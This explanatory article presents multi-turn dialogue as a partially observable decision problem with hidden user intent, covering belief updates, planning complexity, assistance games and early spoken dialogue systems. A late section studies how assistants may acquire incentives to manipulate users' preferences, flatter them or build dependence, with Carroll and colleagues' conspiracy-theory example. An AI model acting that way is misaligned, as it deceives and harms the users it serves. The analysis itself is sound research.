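# Multi-turn dialogue as a decision problem with hidden user intent

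## How can a conversation be described as a decision problem?

In multi-turn dialogue, a person and an assistant program exchange several messages before the person gets what they came for or gives up. The assistant must choose each message without direct access to what the person wants. Decision theory describes choices of this kind with a general model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it. Between 2000 and 2005, several laboratories began applying it to spoken dialogue systems, which take requests by voice. Researchers now apply the same framework to language models, the programs that write the replies in today's chat assistants.

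For example, a customer of a travel site has two bookings, A and B, and writes "cancel my booking" to the site's assistant, which could mean either one. The assistant gives A a probability of 0.8, perhaps because the customer was looking at it a minute ago. It can cancel A, cancel B, or ask which one the customer means. The latent intent is what the customer wants from the conversation, including any constraints such as a full refund. The assistant cannot observe this intent and can rely only on the messages. A turn is one assistant message together with the customer's reply to it.

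### From the Markov decision process to the POMDP

The POMDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a simpler model in which nothing is hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state, which is called the Markov property. An agent in an MDP may be quite unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

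If the assistant could see the customer's intent, the booking conversation would be a simple MDP. The assistant would look up which booking the customer wants to cancel and cancel it. A POMDP has the same four parts, but the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The observation's probability depends on the state and on the action the agent has just taken. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) write the full model as a list of eight elements, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ, b₀).

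| Element | Meaning | In the booking conversation |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | the customer wants A cancelled, or wants B cancelled |
| A | actions | cancel A, cancel B, ask "Which booking?" |
| T | transition probabilities | a question leaves the intent as it was; a cancellation ends the conversation |
| R | rewards | a gain for the right cancellation, a loss for the wrong one, a small cost for a question |
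| O | observations | the answer "A" or the answer "B" |
| Z | observation probabilities | a customer who wants A answers "A" 80% of the time, and likewise for B |
| γ | discount factor, from 0 to 1 | how much a reward shrinks if it comes one turn later |
| b₀ | initial belief | 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B |

Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, supplies all these numbers for a toy travel system with three cities. There are 6 journeys the traveller might want, 9 possible records of what the system has already asked and confirmed, 18 things the traveller might say, and 2 possibilities for whether this is the first turn, which gives 6 × 9 × 18 × 2 = 1,944 states. The system gains 10 points for the right ticket, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for each question. The same payoffs can be used for the two bookings.

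In a conversation, the discount factor γ can be interpreted as the probability that the customer stays after each turn. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward when the run has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. With γ at 0.95, the customer has a one-in-twenty chance of leaving after each turn.

The action set deliberately includes both questions and cancellations. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly everything an agent does has both effects. In their example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives late, while one that drives on and crashes learns that it was in a dead end. Cancelling booking A can also provide information, if the customer is still there to object. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include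 this effect in their model of conversation in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. After the assistant acts, the user may end the exchange or send a correction, which counts as evidence about the intent just as an answer would.

### What the hidden state contains

In the table, the state consists only of the user's intent. Spoken dialogue systems needed a fuller state because speech recognisers make errors, so the system cannot be sure even of what the user said. Young and colleagues therefore split the state into three components, s = (g, u, h).

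The first, g, is the user's goal, or latent intent. Williams gives the example of a flight from London to Boston on November 23 in economy class. The second, u, is what the user actually said in the latest utterance, rather than the recogniser's output. The third, h, is the dialogue history, which covers whatever the designer thinks is worth tracking about earlier turns, such as whether the departure city has come up and whether the user has confirmed it. The history counts as hidden because, as Young observes in *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management*, a system builds its record from uncertain estimates of what users said and wanted, so the record is uncertain too.

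Since the assistant cannot know s, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states, and revises it after every observation. Write a for the assistant's last action, o′ for the new observation, and s and s′ for the state before and after. Bayes' rule then gives

b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right carries the old belief forward through whatever may have changed during the turn. The factor before it scales each state by how well that state would explain the new observation, and η is the constant that makes the results add up to one. Putting the three components in place of s, and assuming that each depends only on a few of the others, Young and colleagues obtain

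b′(g′, u′, h′) = η · P(o′ | u′) · P(u′ | g′, a) · Σ_g P(g′ | g, a) · Σ_h P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) · b(g, h)

The factor P(o′ | u′) is the observation model. It gives the probability that the recogniser outputs o′ when the user said u′, so it accounts for all the mishearing. The factor P(u′ | g′, a) is the user action model, which gives the probability that a user with goal g′ says u′ in reply to the assistant's action a. It describes how often users answer the question, name the wrong thing or volunteer something else. The assistant's estimate of what a user with a given intent would say, in whatever form, is its user model.

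P(g′ | g, a) is the goal transition model, the probability that the user has changed their mind since the last turn. Young considers it of limited concern in many applications because users seldom change their minds. The history model, P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a), updates the record. It is usually a fixed rule that assigns probability one to the record that fits what has happened and zero to the rest.

The independence assumptions are debatable. Young and colleagues assume that what users say depends on their goal and on the last thing the system said. Williams lets both what users say and changes in their goal depend on the dialogue history as well. This allows for a user who answers differently when the system asks the same question a third time, but it requires estimating more probabilities.

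### One update by hand

Suppose the assistant asks "Which booking, A or B?" The customer's intent does not change and there is no record worth tracking, so the last two factors drop out. The remaining two, the observation model and the user action model, together give an 80% chance that the assistant receives the right answer. How the error is divided between them does not affect the belief about the goal. The figure is 80% if the customer always names the right booking but the line garbles one answer in five, or if the line is perfect but the customer names the wrong booking one time in five. It is also 80% if the customer is right 90% of the time and the line is right 87.5% of the time, counting the rare case in which two errors cancel out.

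| | Customer wants A | Customer wants B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Belief × probability of answering "A" | 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Belief after "A" | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Belief × probability of answering "B" | 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Belief after "B" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The answer "A" raises the assistant's belief that the customer wants A from 0.8 to 0.94. The answer "B" lowers it only to 0.5, because the earlier grounds for A were exactly as strong as the new evidence against it. The sums in the last column are the probabilities, before the assistant asks, that the customer will answer "A" (0.68) or "B" (0.32).

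A cruder assistant would rule out A as soon as the user said "B". In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this habit, using a planning method that picks yes/no questions and deletes every hypothesis an answer contradicts. In a game of Twenty Questions over 111 things, with a language model both asking and answering, the method found the answer in 60.4% of games. They then softened the probabilities, so that a contradicted hypothesis became less likely but stayed in play, and let the program stop at 80% confidence. Success rose to 90.1%, and the average game lengthened from 7.2 questions to 12.8. Changing the stopping rule alone had no effect. On a set of murder mysteries with five suspects each, the same changes raised success only from 29% to 33%, which is within the margin of error, so careful updating does not make up for poor evidence or bad questions.

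The assistant's belief is accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate it are accurate. After the answer "A", the assistant estimates that it has about a one in seventeen chance of being wrong. If customers are actually right only 60% of the time, the chance is one in seven, and the assistant's estimate will not reflect this. A second "A" would raise the belief from 0.94 to about 0.98, but only if it is new evidence. To keep the computation manageable, Arnould and colleagues explicitly assume that each answer is independent of the others given the true hypothesis. This assumption fails when a customer has mixed up the two booking numbers and so gives the same wrong answer twice.

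The possibility that users change their minds also changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customer has switched from one booking to the other since the last turn. The belief in A then falls from 0.8 to 0.74 before the answer arrives, and an answer of "B" lowers it to 0.42, making B the more likely booking. The more likely users are to change their minds, the less weight old evidence should have relative to new. Recent papers differ on whether to include this. *IntentRL* (2026), which studies an agent that questions users before a long research task begins, holds the intent constant for the whole dialogue. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets it change from turn to turn as the user reveals a detail, revises one or switches to another function. Constant intent is probably a close enough approximation when a customer wants to cancel a booking, but it would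 be a strange assumption for an afternoon of joint work on a document.

### Policy, value and the Bellman equation

A policy π is a rule that picks the next action. In an MDP, it maps states to actions. In a POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state, so the policy uses the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over states. A policy that used only the most probable intent would choose the same action whether the agent gave intent A a probability of 0.94 or 0.55. Kaelbling and colleagues call the full distribution a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has computed it correctly, nothing more in the record of past actions and observations would improve its estimate of the present state. The POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, which the agent always knows.

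The value of a policy at a belief b is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts from b and follows the policy to the end, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(b) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The best achievable value, written V(b) without the superscript, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

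The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next belief, discounted by one step. The immediate reward r(b, a) is an average over the states, weighted by the belief b. Each observation that might follow the action would produce a new belief b′, and the second term averages the values of these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each observation. The best action has the largest total.

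If the assistant has only one action left, then under Williams's payoffs, cancelling A at a belief of 0.8 in A is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. At 0.94 it is worth 8.8, and at 0.5 either cancellation is worth 0 on average. A plot of the best value against the belief is V-shaped, highest at the ends, where the assistant is sure which booking is meant, and lowest in the middle. With more steps left, the plot may have more segments, but Kaelbling and colleagues prove that for any finite number of steps it is still made of straight segments and convex, so it never bulges upwards. The value of asking the question is 0.68 times the value at 0.94 plus 0.32 times the value at 0.5, minus the 1 point lost by asking. Whether asking is better than cancelling depends on the payoffs and on how reliable the answers are.

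The equation is much harder to solve than to write down, because a complete plan has to specify an action for every possible sequence of answers. With three actions and two possible answers, there are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Good algorithms discard most of them early, since many plans are never the best at any belief, but this is not enough for a realistic system. Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately sized dialogue system can have more than ten billion states, and as many actions and observations, and conclude that only approximations are practical.

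### The language model as a policy

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the model as already a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. This formulation has no hidden information and does not include the user's intent.

Much of the training that shaped chat assistants used a similarly short problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on human preferences as a degenerate MDP with a single step. The prompt is the only state, the model writes one reply, a scorer gives the reply a number, and the episode ends. The question "Which booking?" is therefore scored only as a reply, because the episode ends before the customer can answer. For agents that act over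 many steps, the paper uses a POMDP, and the objective changes from the expected score of one reply to the expected discounted sum of rewards over the whole sequence.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formulates conversation as a decision problem. The state consists of the conversation history, which the assistant sees, and the user's latent goal, which it does not. Each action is a whole message from the assistant. The observation is the user's next message, whose probability depends on the history, the assistant's message and the goal. A single reward between 0 and 1 comes at the end of the conversation. The discount factor is 1 because the conversations are finite.

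This version has no explicit belief, and the policy takes the transcript itself as input. In principle this loses nothing, because the history determines the current belief once the initial belief and the model's probabilities are given, so any rule that uses beliefs has an equivalent that uses histories. Whether a particular network has learned anything like Bayes' rule is an empirical question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) explicitly takes this approach. Its policy uses the visible history to choose between thinking, asking and answering, and a reward at each turn guides it in place of a belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the belief outside the policy. Their program has a language model propose a handful of possible intents in plain words, weights each by how well it fits the conversation, and uses these weights to compare asking with acting. They first describe the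 conversation as a game between two players who share a reward, which becomes a POMDP once they fix a model of how the user behaves. Exact planning is infeasible for them too, so the program looks only a step or so ahead.

Small tables like those in the booking example can also be used when the model writes free text. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, gives every ambiguous request finite lists of intents and meaningful questions. The model under test can write anything, and the benchmark software matches each question to the nearest one on the list or marks it as unsupported. An unsupported question leaves the belief unchanged.

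Usually, though, the language model does the whole job. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the policy. The policy's input is the transcript, which begins with "cancel my booking", and its action is the next message, whether a question or a cancellation. When the customer replies, the same weights process a transcript that is two messages longer.

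## What is hidden when the assistant can read the whole conversation?

Spoken dialogue systems needed a hidden state partly because speech recognisers make errors. In a typed conversation, the assistant receives "cancel my booking" exactly as the customer wrote it and can reread every earlier message. The full history also satisfies the Markov property, because it contains the whole past and nothing further back could improve a prediction of the next message. An MDP with the history as its state therefore seems sufficient, and a POMDP seems unnecessary.

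The dialogue can be modeled without loss as an MDP whose state is the whole conversation, but to specify that MDP, a designer needs the same distribution over intents that the POMDP uses.

### Why histories and beliefs have the same value

An MDP over histories needs the probability of each possible next message o and the expected reward of each action a. Customers with different intents can produce the same history h, so both quantities are averages over the intents g that h leaves open:

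P(o | h, a) = Σ_g b_h(g) · P(o | g, a)

r(h, a) = Σ_g b_h(g) · R(g, a)

Here b_h(g) is the assistant's belief after history h. As in the booking example, the equations assume that the user's reply depends only on their intent and the assistant's last message. The history then affects both quantities only through the belief.

Suppose two histories lead to the same belief and the assistant has one action left. Each action has the same expected reward after either history, so the best achievable value is also the same. With two actions left, the expected immediate rewards again match. Each reply is equally likely after either history and leads to the same new belief, so the best achievable value from the last action is the same too. The same reasoning extends to any number of actions. The best policy based on beliefs therefore achieves exactly the same expected reward as the best policy based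 on histories. If users also react to older parts of the conversation, as Williams allows, the assistant has to keep a record of those parts alongside the belief, and the argument still holds.

The belief usually contains much less information than the history. In the booking example, each answer "A" multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and each "B" divides them by four. Ten answers can come in 1,024 different sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs, because their order doesn't matter. An assistant that has received one "A" and one "B" is back at its starting belief of 0.8. If it has as many turns left as it had at the start, it should do what it would have done then.

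The hidden intent also determines the reward. Two customers can write identical messages, yet cancelling A gains 10 points with one and loses 10 with the other. The MDP over histories leaves intent out of the state, so its reward function averages over the possible intents. At a belief of 0.8 that the customer wants A cancelled, the reward for cancelling it is 6 points.

A more serious objection concerns where the states come from. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a POMDP starts from a set of states and their transition probabilities, while web pages, terminals and chat windows supply only text. A state in effect condenses the history, and the details it can safely drop depend on the goal. Two histories that are interchangeable for someone writing a summary may differ in a way that matters to someone making a purchase. A single state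 representation that suited every goal would have to keep almost the whole history.

This counts against a universal state for all conversations, but less against one for a travel site's assistant, whose designer can list the likely intents in advance. The remedy Jeong and colleagues propose doesn't solve the problem either. Their agent writes down a checkable condition before each action and then tests the result against it, but the final condition, the goal, comes with the task, and an assistant in a conversation isn't given the goal.

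Summaries that follow the user's intent seem to help in practice. *U-Fold* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant with tools as a POMDP whose state combines the contents of a database with the state of the user. The program stores the full history, but at every user message it writes a new summary of the user's goals and constraints and a list of remaining tasks, which the assistant then acts on. Across nine sets of customer-service and similar tasks, assistants using the summaries scored on average 1.1 to 3.4 points higher than those using the full history, depending on which of five models was used. Two earlier methods that compress the history without tracking intent mostly did worse than the full history, and U-Fold's average lead over one of them reached 27 points.

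A summary contains nothing that the full conversation lacks, so a perfect policy could not gain from one. Actual models overlook things in long texts, so a good summary can help them. These summaries describe what the user seems to want without assigning probabilities to the alternatives, so they are not beliefs in the formal sense.

### Goals, knowledge and meaning

Young and colleagues split the state into the user's goal, the user's actual words and the dialogue history, and treated all three as hidden. When the user types, the assistant can see the words, but it still has to infer what they mean, and it learns little about what the user knows.

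The goal is hidden when the customer could want either A or B cancelled. An assistant may have to act before it knows which, and a plan that suits the most likely goal can make another impossible. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting under this uncertainty. One assistant picks the action that is best on average over the possible goals, weighted by their probability. The other draws a goal at random according to its probability and follows the best plan for it. The paper describes a case in which the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable. The averaging assistant kept both goals reachable, and the one that drew at random was less safe. On the one puzzle where the inferred goal probabilities were wrong, though, averaging failed and drawing at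 random sometimes helped.

The user's knowledge can be hidden even when the goal is clear. Suppose a customer believes that every cancellation on the site passes through a refund page. They don't ask for a refund because they expect to get one anyway. The assistant then takes a faster route that cancels without a refund. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) formalises this kind of misunderstanding. Its method identifies bottlenecks, the states that every successful route passes through in the person's own model of the task. To test a state, the method penalises passing through it, gives a small reward for reaching the goal, and checks whether the best plan avoids the state. A bottleneck might be something the person wants but has no reason to mention, or it might be merely unavoidable, like the login page, so the assistant has to find out which ones the person cares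 about.

An utterance can be ambiguous even when the user has a clear goal and knows the relevant facts. If booking A departs on a Friday and booking B returns on a Friday, "cancel the Friday one" could refer to either. The customer knows both bookings and which one they want to cancel, and probably hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

The assistant needs different messages in these cases. Asking "Which booking do you mean?" settles the Friday request, but it doesn't help a customer who is wrong about refunds. They will answer correctly and still be disappointed by the outcome. The assistant has to tell that customer how refunds work, which may change what they ask for.

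### When the goal stays fixed

The model is simpler if the goal doesn't change during the conversation. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal MDP for this case, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats it more fully. At the start of each episode, the user draws a goal from a finite set. The user and the assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The definition includes the user's policy, which gives the probability of each user action for each state and goal. This policy doesn't have to be good.

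When only the user's goal is hidden, the problem is a collection of MDPs, one per goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot see which. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study a more general version in *RL for Latent MDPs*. Each episode takes place in one of M possible MDPs, drawn at the start and fixed until the end, and each MDP has its own transitions and rewards. The agent's belief is a list of M probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each transition and reward.

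A fixed goal makes the problem no easier to solve in the worst case. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes. Problems in P have algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For problems in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the standard results for MDPs and POMDPs, and the papers on hidden goals give the rest.

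| Planning problem, with all probabilities known | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP in which actions have certain effects | NP-complete |
| Hidden-goal MDP, even if actions have certain effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Latent MDP | PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as all of PSPACE) |

The results for POMDPs and hidden-goal MDPs concern whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. The third and fourth rows differ because a hidden-goal MDP includes a user, who may behave randomly even in a deterministic world. In the proof by Fern and colleagues, each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula. The user and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, the user at random, and the assistant earns a point if the user's secret clause ends up true. The assistant can be certain of the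 point only if it has a strategy that works whatever values the user chooses, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is a well-known PSPACE-complete problem.

Fern and colleagues observe that the user in the proof reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information, whereas most people's actions soon reveal their goals. They therefore define a more benign problem, in which the assistant can only offer help. A good offer earns one point, and the user can ignore a bad one without penalty, as when a file browser suggests folders. Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete, but a very simple rule does well. The assistant tracks which goals fit everything observed so far and makes the offer that is acceptable under the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

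Each time the user rejects an offer, the total probability of the goals still on the list falls by at least half. A goal with initial probability p can therefore stay on the list through at most log₂(1/p) rejections. Averaging over the goals shows that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the initial distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the user rejects at most ten suggestions. For some problems, no policy can get below half of that logarithm. The guarantee assumes that a bad offer does no harm, so it applies to an assistant that suggests cancelling A but not to one that cancels it without asking.

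So far the assistant has known all the probabilities. Kwon and colleagues prove that when an agent has to learn them, for some latent MDPs with M hidden MDPs, S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes. With ten states and ten actions, and leaving out ε and constant factors, this is 2,500 episodes for two hidden MDPs, 3.2 million for five, and ten billion for ten. The hard cases work like a combination lock: only one sequence of actions is rewarded, under one of the hidden MDPs, and every wrong sequence gives no reward and no information.

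The problem is easier if the agent learns after each episode which MDP it was in. Kwon and colleagues show that its total shortfall then grows only with the square root of the number of actions taken, so the average shortfall tends to zero, and a polynomial number of episodes is enough to make it small. They assume a separate planner that can find good policies for a known model, and they measure the shortfall against what that planner can achieve. In their experiment with seven hidden MDPs, the agent converged on the optimal policy when it was told afterwards which MDP it had been in, but got stuck with a worse policy when it had to infer this from a poor initial model.

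Dialogue systems can realistically get labels for users' intents after the conversation. A company can ask customers at the end what they wanted, and a designer who trains on simulated users knows their intents from the start. Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee without labels, but it requires a good initial model and that every action in every state produce noticeably different results under different hidden MDPs. Conversations don't meet the second requirement, because an action such as saying "One moment, please" gets much the same reply from every customer.

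### The user as a player

All these models treat the user as part of the environment, even though users try to make themselves understood. An assistance game, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the user as a second player. Both players receive the same reward, but only the user knows the intent it depends on.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the framework to conversation. The state consists of the outside world and the messages so far. The user starts with a request, and then the assistant and user take turns. The reward is the value of the outcome to the user, given their intent, minus the burden of reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions.

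Solving the game means choosing both players' policies together. Suppose customers who want A cancelled write "cancel my booking", and customers who want B always name it. An assistant that relies on this convention never has to ask which booking to cancel. The opposite convention and many others would work equally well, but only if both players follow the same one, and real customers haven't agreed to any of them.

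Designers avoid this problem by fixing the user's policy in advance, which turns the game into a POMDP. The fixed policy serves as the user action model in the belief update. The resulting solution is optimal only for users whose behavior matches that policy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a prompted language model as this policy, and their algorithm for choosing between questions and actions builds on it.

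A fixed user policy can react to what the assistant writes in the current conversation, but it cannot adapt to the assistant's habits across conversations. If a new version of the travel assistant always asks which booking the customer means, customers may stop specifying it. The assistant's policy, which was optimal under the old user model, would then have made that model less accurate.

Fixing the policy may also reduce computation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning for two or more cooperating agents who each see only part of the situation is complete for NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and provably includes problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. In a conversation, both players read the same messages and only the intent is private, so the game may well be easier than the general case covered by the theorem.

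### Intents that unfold, change or respond to the assistant

Two turns after asking for a flight to Boston, a customer writes "it has to be refundable". Perhaps they wanted this all along and have only now mentioned it. Then the intent is constant, only the belief changes, and all the earlier messages are still good evidence. Or perhaps their plans have just become uncertain. Then the intent itself has changed, and other things they said earlier may no longer hold either. The message is the same in both cases. An assistant that wrongly assumes a change will discard valid constraints, while one that wrongly assumes a constant intent will hold on to obsolete ones. (Tests of how well current models cope with changing requests belong with the other evidence on their behaviour.)

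The assistant needs a goal transition model, P(g′ | g), to allow for changes in the user's goal. Assistants that personalise their answers often lack one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalisation aims at the preferences the system currently infers, and so does not allow for changes in the user or in society.

The assistant's own messages can change the intent too. Suppose a customer asks to cancel booking A, and the assistant replies that the fare is non-refundable but the date can be moved for free. The customer now wants to move the date. If we describe the underlying goal as avoiding losing money, that goal hasn't changed, and the assistant has only supplied a fact. Other changes affect the underlying goal itself, and to describe them the model needs P(g′ | g, a), in which the next intent g′ depends on the current intent g and the assistant's action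 a.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, build a program called PUMA around such a model. They give the example of a patient who writes "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased with the progress or thinking of stopping. Each possibility calls for a different reply, and the reply may change how the patient feels. PUMA keeps a belief over the user's hidden state. One part of its model predicts how each possible reply would shift that state, and another predicts what a user in a given state would write. PUMA updates the belief by minimising variational free energy, and minimising it exactly gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

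To choose a reply, PUMA looks one step ahead and picks the action a with the lowest expected free energy:

G(a) = E[ H(next belief) ] + E[ −log p_pref(next message) ]

H is entropy, so the first term favours replies that are expected to leave less uncertainty about the user. The second term favours replies likely to produce the user messages the system prefers, where p_pref is a probability distribution representing that preference.

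Luo and colleagues test PUMA on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is the client's stage, one of three that run from not considering change to preparing for it. A language model plays the clients, who all start at the first stage. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the counsellor, PUMA brought 75.9% of the clients to the preparation stage, against 52% for the best competing method. Removing either the belief or the expected-free-energy rule lowered the figure to 62.1%. The percentages are consistent with a pool of 29 clients, which would make each drop a difference of four clients. The results depend on how the simulator moves clients between stages, so they are only weak evidence about real patients. On session transcripts from the original dataset, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of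 the time, barely better than a long prompt at 66.7%, but it was much better at predicting the next stage.

The formula for G(a) contains no reward for the user. The preferred outcomes are the system's, and in this case the preferred outcome is that the client becomes ready to change. This is reasonable in counselling, where people may come because they want help changing. A shop could use the same formula with a purchase as the preferred outcome.

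### Whose reward should the assistant maximise?

An instruction to act on the user's preferences instead of the system's is ambiguous once the assistant can change the user's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this ambiguity in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change θ. The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under the reward function of every θ the person might come to have.

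In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The original Bob values each showing at −100 and, we can suppose, showing nothing at 0. After the first showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each later one at +100. If the system shows him the theories at all ten steps, Bob's valuations at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, which favours showing them. By the original Bob's values, the total would be −1,000.

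A system that adds up the user's reactions as they occur will therefore convert Bob whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks implicitly have this objective. Judging everything by the user's initial preferences instead creates a problem they call reward lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one. Likewise, a therapy chatbot trained on what a client approves of at the first session would encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the client might later have come to question. PUMA's clients begin with no interest in changing, so their initial preference might be to be left alone.

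The ambiguity would remain even if the assistant could see θ perfectly at every moment. Adding θ to the state doesn't help, because the model still has to specify whose reward function applies to each step. The mathematics alone can't settle that choice, since Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If Bob hates his first exercise class and then comes to love exercise, most people would favour the later Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

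One partial remedy is to limit how far ahead the assistant plans. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a small model in which an assistant can either answer as helpfully as possible or flatter the user and build dependence. Flattery lowers approval now, but a user who relies on the assistant more will rate the same answers higher later. With a discount factor of 0.95 and slowly growing reliance, the best policy never flatters in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but the model shows how an assistant trained on longer conversations could acquire an incentive to flatter that an otherwise identical assistant trained on shorter ones lacks. Short horizons are not safe in general, since Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

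*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the assistant's influence on the user's preferences directly. It compares the user's expected preferences under the assistant's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. But a cap on the size of a change doesn't distinguish manipulation from useful information. Telling a customer that their fare is non-refundable may completely change what they want in one turn. This honest message uses up much of the permitted influence if the baseline assistant never mentions refunds, but none if it always does.

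## What did spoken dialogue systems gain from tracking the user's goal?

The engineers who brought POMDPs to dialogue worried that their systems often misheard users, a more basic problem than changing preferences. Williams reports that in telephone systems AT&T ran commercially, the speech recogniser got 92.1% of answers to yes/no questions right, but only 77.6% of answers that named a city and state. It gave each result a confidence score, which estimated the probability that the result was correct, and the system rejected results below a threshold. For cities and states, the system accepted a correct result 60.3% of the time and still accepted a wrong one 4.9% of the time. If both figures are shares of all answers, it rejected a correct result about once in every six answers.

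One speech recognition error could derail a conversation. Williams reprints the transcript of a call to Communicator, a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University, in which the caller gave their name and the recogniser output "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "Neither", got the same question again, gave in and said "Georgia", and the system began to plan a flight from Athens. The system kept only one version of what the caller wanted, so it had no alternative to fall back on.

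### From the system's record to the user's intention

Young and colleagues credit Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini with the idea of treating dialogue as an MDP and learning the policy from rewards. Levin and Pieraccini first explored it in 1997 and published a fuller account with Wieland Eckert in 2000. Until then, designers had drawn flow charts specifying what the system should do in each situation. With an MDP, the designer sets the rewards and an algorithm works out the policy.

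The state in such a model was the system's own record of the conversation, such as how much of the information needed to book a flight it had collected. The system could read this record directly, so nothing in the model was hidden. But the record could be wrong. If the recogniser transcribed another name as "Athens", the record would list Athens as the departure city, and the policy could not account for the possible error.

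Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, treated the user's intention as the state. They built a dialogue manager, the program that chooses what a dialogue system does next, for a prototype nursing-home robot called Flo. Flo could tell people the time, their medication schedule and what was on three TV channels, and could drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. The model had 13 states, such as wanting to know what is on NBC, and 16 observations, each a keyword or nonsense. Ten of the robot's 20 actions carried out requests, and the other ten asked for clarification or confirmation. Satisfying a request gained 100 points, most wrong actions lost 100, and a relevant question lost about 1. The penalty for driving off at the wrong time was especially large.

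Flo's microphone was on the robot, some way from the speaker, and picked up background noise. When one user wanted the robot to go to the bedroom, the speech recogniser produced "go to the that pretty good what", and the robot asked where. The recogniser transcribed the reply as "that that hello be", so the robot asked for confirmation. It set off only after the recogniser had picked up the word "bedroom".

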